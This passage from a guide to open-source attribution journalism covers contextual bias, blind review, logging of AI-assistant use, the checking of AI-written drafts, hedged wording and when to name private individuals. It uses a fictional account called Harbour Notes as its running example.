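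Forensic scientists have the same problem. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes research in which experts learned that an earlier evaluation had wrongly declared a fingerprint match. They were then likely to abandon their own previous match and answer "no match" or "cannot decide". The article also cites a review that found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

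Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains, the examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before she sees the suspect's print. She may then revise her first analysis, but only within limits, and she has to document each change, so the record shows any similarities she found only after seeing the suspect's print. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because of the circular reasoning in the Madrid case.

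An expanded version covers other kinds of information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that examiners begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a handwriting expert would study the disputed letter before seeing anything the suspect had written. The evidence for these procedures comes largely from experiments that show how context misleads people. There is much less evidence of how many wrong conclusions unmasking prevents.

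The examiner also has to make a judgment before seeing the software's score. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a candidate looked more like the criminal if they had read that he committed similar crimes, or if the software had supposedly given him a higher similarity score. The researchers had assigned both kinds of information at random. All the candidates were innocent, yet 57% of participants picked one in the test with criminal histories and 74% did so in the test with scores. Some would have picked someone anyway, so these percentages don't measure the size of the bias. But the results are a good reason to hide both the suspect's background and the score from a reviewer.

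For Harbour Notes, a second person could review the material in four stages, writing down her conclusions before moving on:

1. She receives the posts and the registration record, without the suspect's name or the assistant's summary, and notes what they show.
2. She receives the list of explanations in random order and fills in her own matrix.
3. She compares the account with known examples of the agency's work.
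4. She reads the journalist's matrix, the assistant's summary and the draft, and records anything that changes her mind.

The third stage could use an evidence line-up, in which the examiner has to pick the right item from among decoys. The journalist would remove the names from Harbour Notes and five accounts that she knows belong to local people with similar views, then ask a reviewer which of the six most resembles the agency's work. A reviewer who is guessing would pick Harbour Notes one time in six. If a reviewer would pick a real agency account 60% of the time, choosing Harbour Notes has a likelihood ratio of 3.6. A reviewer who sees only Harbour Notes can say that it "looks like the agency" without having to distinguish it from other accounts.

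Blind review has limits in open-source work. A reviewer who reads 200 posts attacking an air-defence plan will probably guess which country the journalist suspects. She also sees only the evidence she is given. If that evidence came from a slanted search, she may reach the same wrong conclusion as the journalist, so she also needs the search log and time to run her own searches.

Another sensible rule is that the reviewer shouldn't already share the suspicion. In *The CACHE study*, people analysed a problem with a collaborative version of ACH. Bias fell substantially among those who worked alone or with people who held different views, but it grew in like-minded groups. This is weak evidence for the rule because, according to Dhami and colleagues, the study had only nine groups of three students.

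She also needs enough authority to delay the story. After the Schiedam case, Dutch police began assigning an investigator from outside the team to challenge its reasoning. Lenz and colleagues cite research suggesting that this encourages critical thinking, but that the effects are subtle and depend heavily on whether the team leader is open to criticism.

### A record that another person can follow

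A reviewer can check an investigation only if she can find out what the investigator did. The Berkeley Protocol, the UN-backed manual for open-source investigations, calls for investigators to work with several hypotheses without favouring one. It also calls for consistent methods, which make findings more accurate and let judges assess the investigation's quality. For material that may go to court, lawyers typically have to establish that it is authentic and show its chain of custody, meaning who held it and what they did with it. The Protocol includes templates for an investigation plan and a data collection form, and advice on validating new tools.

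The manual dates from 2020, before investigators had chatbots. It still applies because it sets out principles instead of rules for particular software, but AI assistants make it harder to achieve one of its aims, which is that somebody else can repeat an investigator's steps. Open-source findings earn trust because they can be repeated in this way. Staff of WITNESS, writing for the Reuters Institute, point out that an assistant's answer can change with the wording and timing of the prompt, who is asking, and updates that the user can't see. On 11 October 2025 they showed several models an image labelled "10 October 2025, Gaza", and none questioned whether the date was plausible, despite reports of a ceasefire. Later tests gave different and more accurate answers.

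Chance alone makes an assistant's answers hard to repeat, even if the model hasn't changed. If an assistant responds to the same prompt by blaming the agency 70% of the time and a sympathiser the other 30%, two runs will agree only 58% of the time.

Investigators can avoid much of this problem by treating an answer as a lead. If the assistant points the journalist to the bus complaint, anyone can open the archived post, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant would find it again. The problem remains if the answer is the evidence, as when a model sorts 2,000 posts into "state propaganda" and "ordinary opinion". The journalist would then have to save every classification, repeat the run, report how often the results agree and have a person check a random sample.

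Saving only the conclusion can hide how the assistant reached it. In another WITNESS test, staff gave Gemini a doctored picture of a supermarket in Kut, Iraq, with a timestamp of 15 October 2025. The building had burned down that July. Asked when the photo was taken, Gemini accepted the timestamp. It mentioned the fire only when asked whether the picture showed the building as it looks now. Without the question, a note that reads "Gemini confirmed the date" would be true but badly misleading.

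The journalist's log should therefore contain at least the following:

| What to keep | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Her suspicion and its probability, written before she opens the assistant | Whether she ended up where she began |
| Every prompt and full answer, including those from abandoned conversations | Whether she named the suspect or kept asking until she got a yes |
| Model name and version, date, settings, and any stored instructions or memory | Whether the assistant already knew her theory, and whether the model has changed since |
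| Search queries, including those that found nothing, with the search engine, language and location | Whether the search favoured one explanation |
| Archived copies of the documents she or the agent opened | Whether the documents support what she wrote |
| Documents that she or the agent rejected or left unopened, with reasons where known | Whether counter-evidence was available |
| Each change to the matrix, with its author and date | Whether a clue gained weight after somebody named a suspect |

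The log should include location and language because search engines tailor their results to the user, as the Citizen Evidence Lab guide explains. Searches in the wrong language may also miss most of what local people have posted. If Harbour Notes' author complained about the bus in the local language, an English search might not find the complaint.

Abandoned conversations are the easiest part of the log to leave out. If four conversations failed to implicate the agency and a fifth did, the four are evidence about how reliable the fifth is. Some commercial products don't disclose their queries or the pages they skipped, and investigators should note this in the log. The log also needs protection because it may contain the names of innocent people. WITNESS staff warn that AI companies may store or expose whatever investigators put into a prompt.

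### Reviewing a draft that an assistant wrote

Police forces already use AI to write incident reports, so these reports are a useful test of how machine-written drafts affect readers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated report of the incident that was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and answered questions about how they perceived the incident.

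The false details damaged people's memory of the incident and influenced their opinion of it, even though they had read a correct version the day before. The effects were larger among participants who identified strongly with the police. A journalist who reads her assistant's draft may similarly start to remember the draft's version instead of what she found, especially if she trusts the assistant.

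The researchers tested two safeguards. Some participants looked for errors as they read, and others watched the officers' body-camera footage. The published summary calls these safeguards "largely effective", while the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. Both descriptions can be right if the safeguards removed most of the harm but not all of it. An editor therefore shouldn't assume that a draft is free of errors just because somebody has read it carefully.

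In open-source work, the equivalent of going back to the footage is looking at the original posts and records. The reviewer should do this before reading the draft, then check each sentence against the saved documents. She should also separate observations from conclusions, because small changes in wording can turn one into the other. For example, the evidence may show that Harbour Notes links to a website registered in the neighbour's capital. The assistant's summary could shorten this to "linked to the capital", the draft to "operates from the capital", and the headline to "foreign account". No single change looks like a lie, but nobody has established that the account is foreign.

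Both safeguards work better against false statements than against omissions. A reviewer could confirm every citation in a draft that never mentions the bus complaint. To catch such an omission, she can check whether the draft includes the strongest evidence against the conclusion from the matrix. The journalist can also write the sentence that makes the attribution before she asks the assistant for any text. If the draft's version is worded more confidently than hers, she should ask what new evidence justifies the change.

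### Wording an uncertain attribution

Many attributions remain uncertain after every check, and the published wording has to reflect this. Heuer asks analysts, in his step on reporting, to discuss how likely all the explanations are, not just the leading one. Vague words make this difficult because readers interpret them differently. Intelligence Community Directive 203 gives US intelligence analysts an official scale, on which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. The directive also requires them to state probability and level of confidence in separate sentences, because readers confuse the two. For example, an analyst can estimate a probability of 60% but have little confidence in that estimate because it depends on a single weak source.

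Some cautious phrases suggest guilt without quite asserting it:

| Wording in the draft | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Harbour Notes has ties to the neighbour's intelligence agency." | "Ties" could mean anything from a shared city to a salary | "Harbour Notes links to a website registered in the neighbour's capital. We don't know who runs either of them." |
| "The posts are consistent with a state operation." | They are just as consistent with a local sympathiser | "A state agency could have written these posts, and so could a local person who shares its views." |
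| "We can't rule out the agency." | Readers may take this as a strong suspicion | "We think it very unlikely that the agency runs the account." |

With the matrix above, the journalist's probability for the agency is about 8%, so the last replacement is accurate. But she also needs a reason to mention the agency at all. If no one else has accused it, she would be spreading a suspicion she doesn't believe. If a minister has already blamed the agency in public, the same sentence is useful to readers, and the bus complaint may be the best part of the story.

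Careful wording also gives the accused only limited protection, because people who share a story often drop its qualifications. In the Brown University case, claims that a student resembled the gunman circulated alongside false statements that police had named the student.

### When to name a private person

Naming an individual needs a higher standard than naming an organisation, because a private person has fewer ways to respond and may face threats within hours. One way to set the threshold is to compare the two possible outcomes. Let *B* be the benefit of naming the right person and *L* the harm of naming an innocent one, each compared with publishing the story without a name. Naming is justified only if the probability *p* that she has the right person satisfies

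$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

If the harm is 19 times as great as the benefit, the threshold is 95%. Even then, a newsroom that named 100 people at exactly that probability would expect to accuse five innocent people.

This assumes that the journalist's probabilities are accurate, and people often become overconfident after using an assistant. If she is right only 85% of the time when she feels 95% sure, the number of innocent people triples to 15. A newsroom should therefore not rely on a percentage alone. It could also require evidence that doesn't depend on a resemblance or a model's answer, a second source that didn't rely on the first, and a reviewer who reached the same name without being told it. Before publication, someone should also put the accusation to the person and check the reply, because the best evidence of innocence may be private.

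The benefit of publishing a name depends on why the public needs it. It may be large if the person is a minister's adviser who secretly runs a network of fake accounts. But suppose the journalist is 99% sure that a retired teacher writes Harbour Notes because he dislikes the air-defence plan. She can report that a local resident runs the account and that she found no sign of foreign control. Publishing his name would add almost nothing to that story and could bring strangers to his door, so she should still leave it out.
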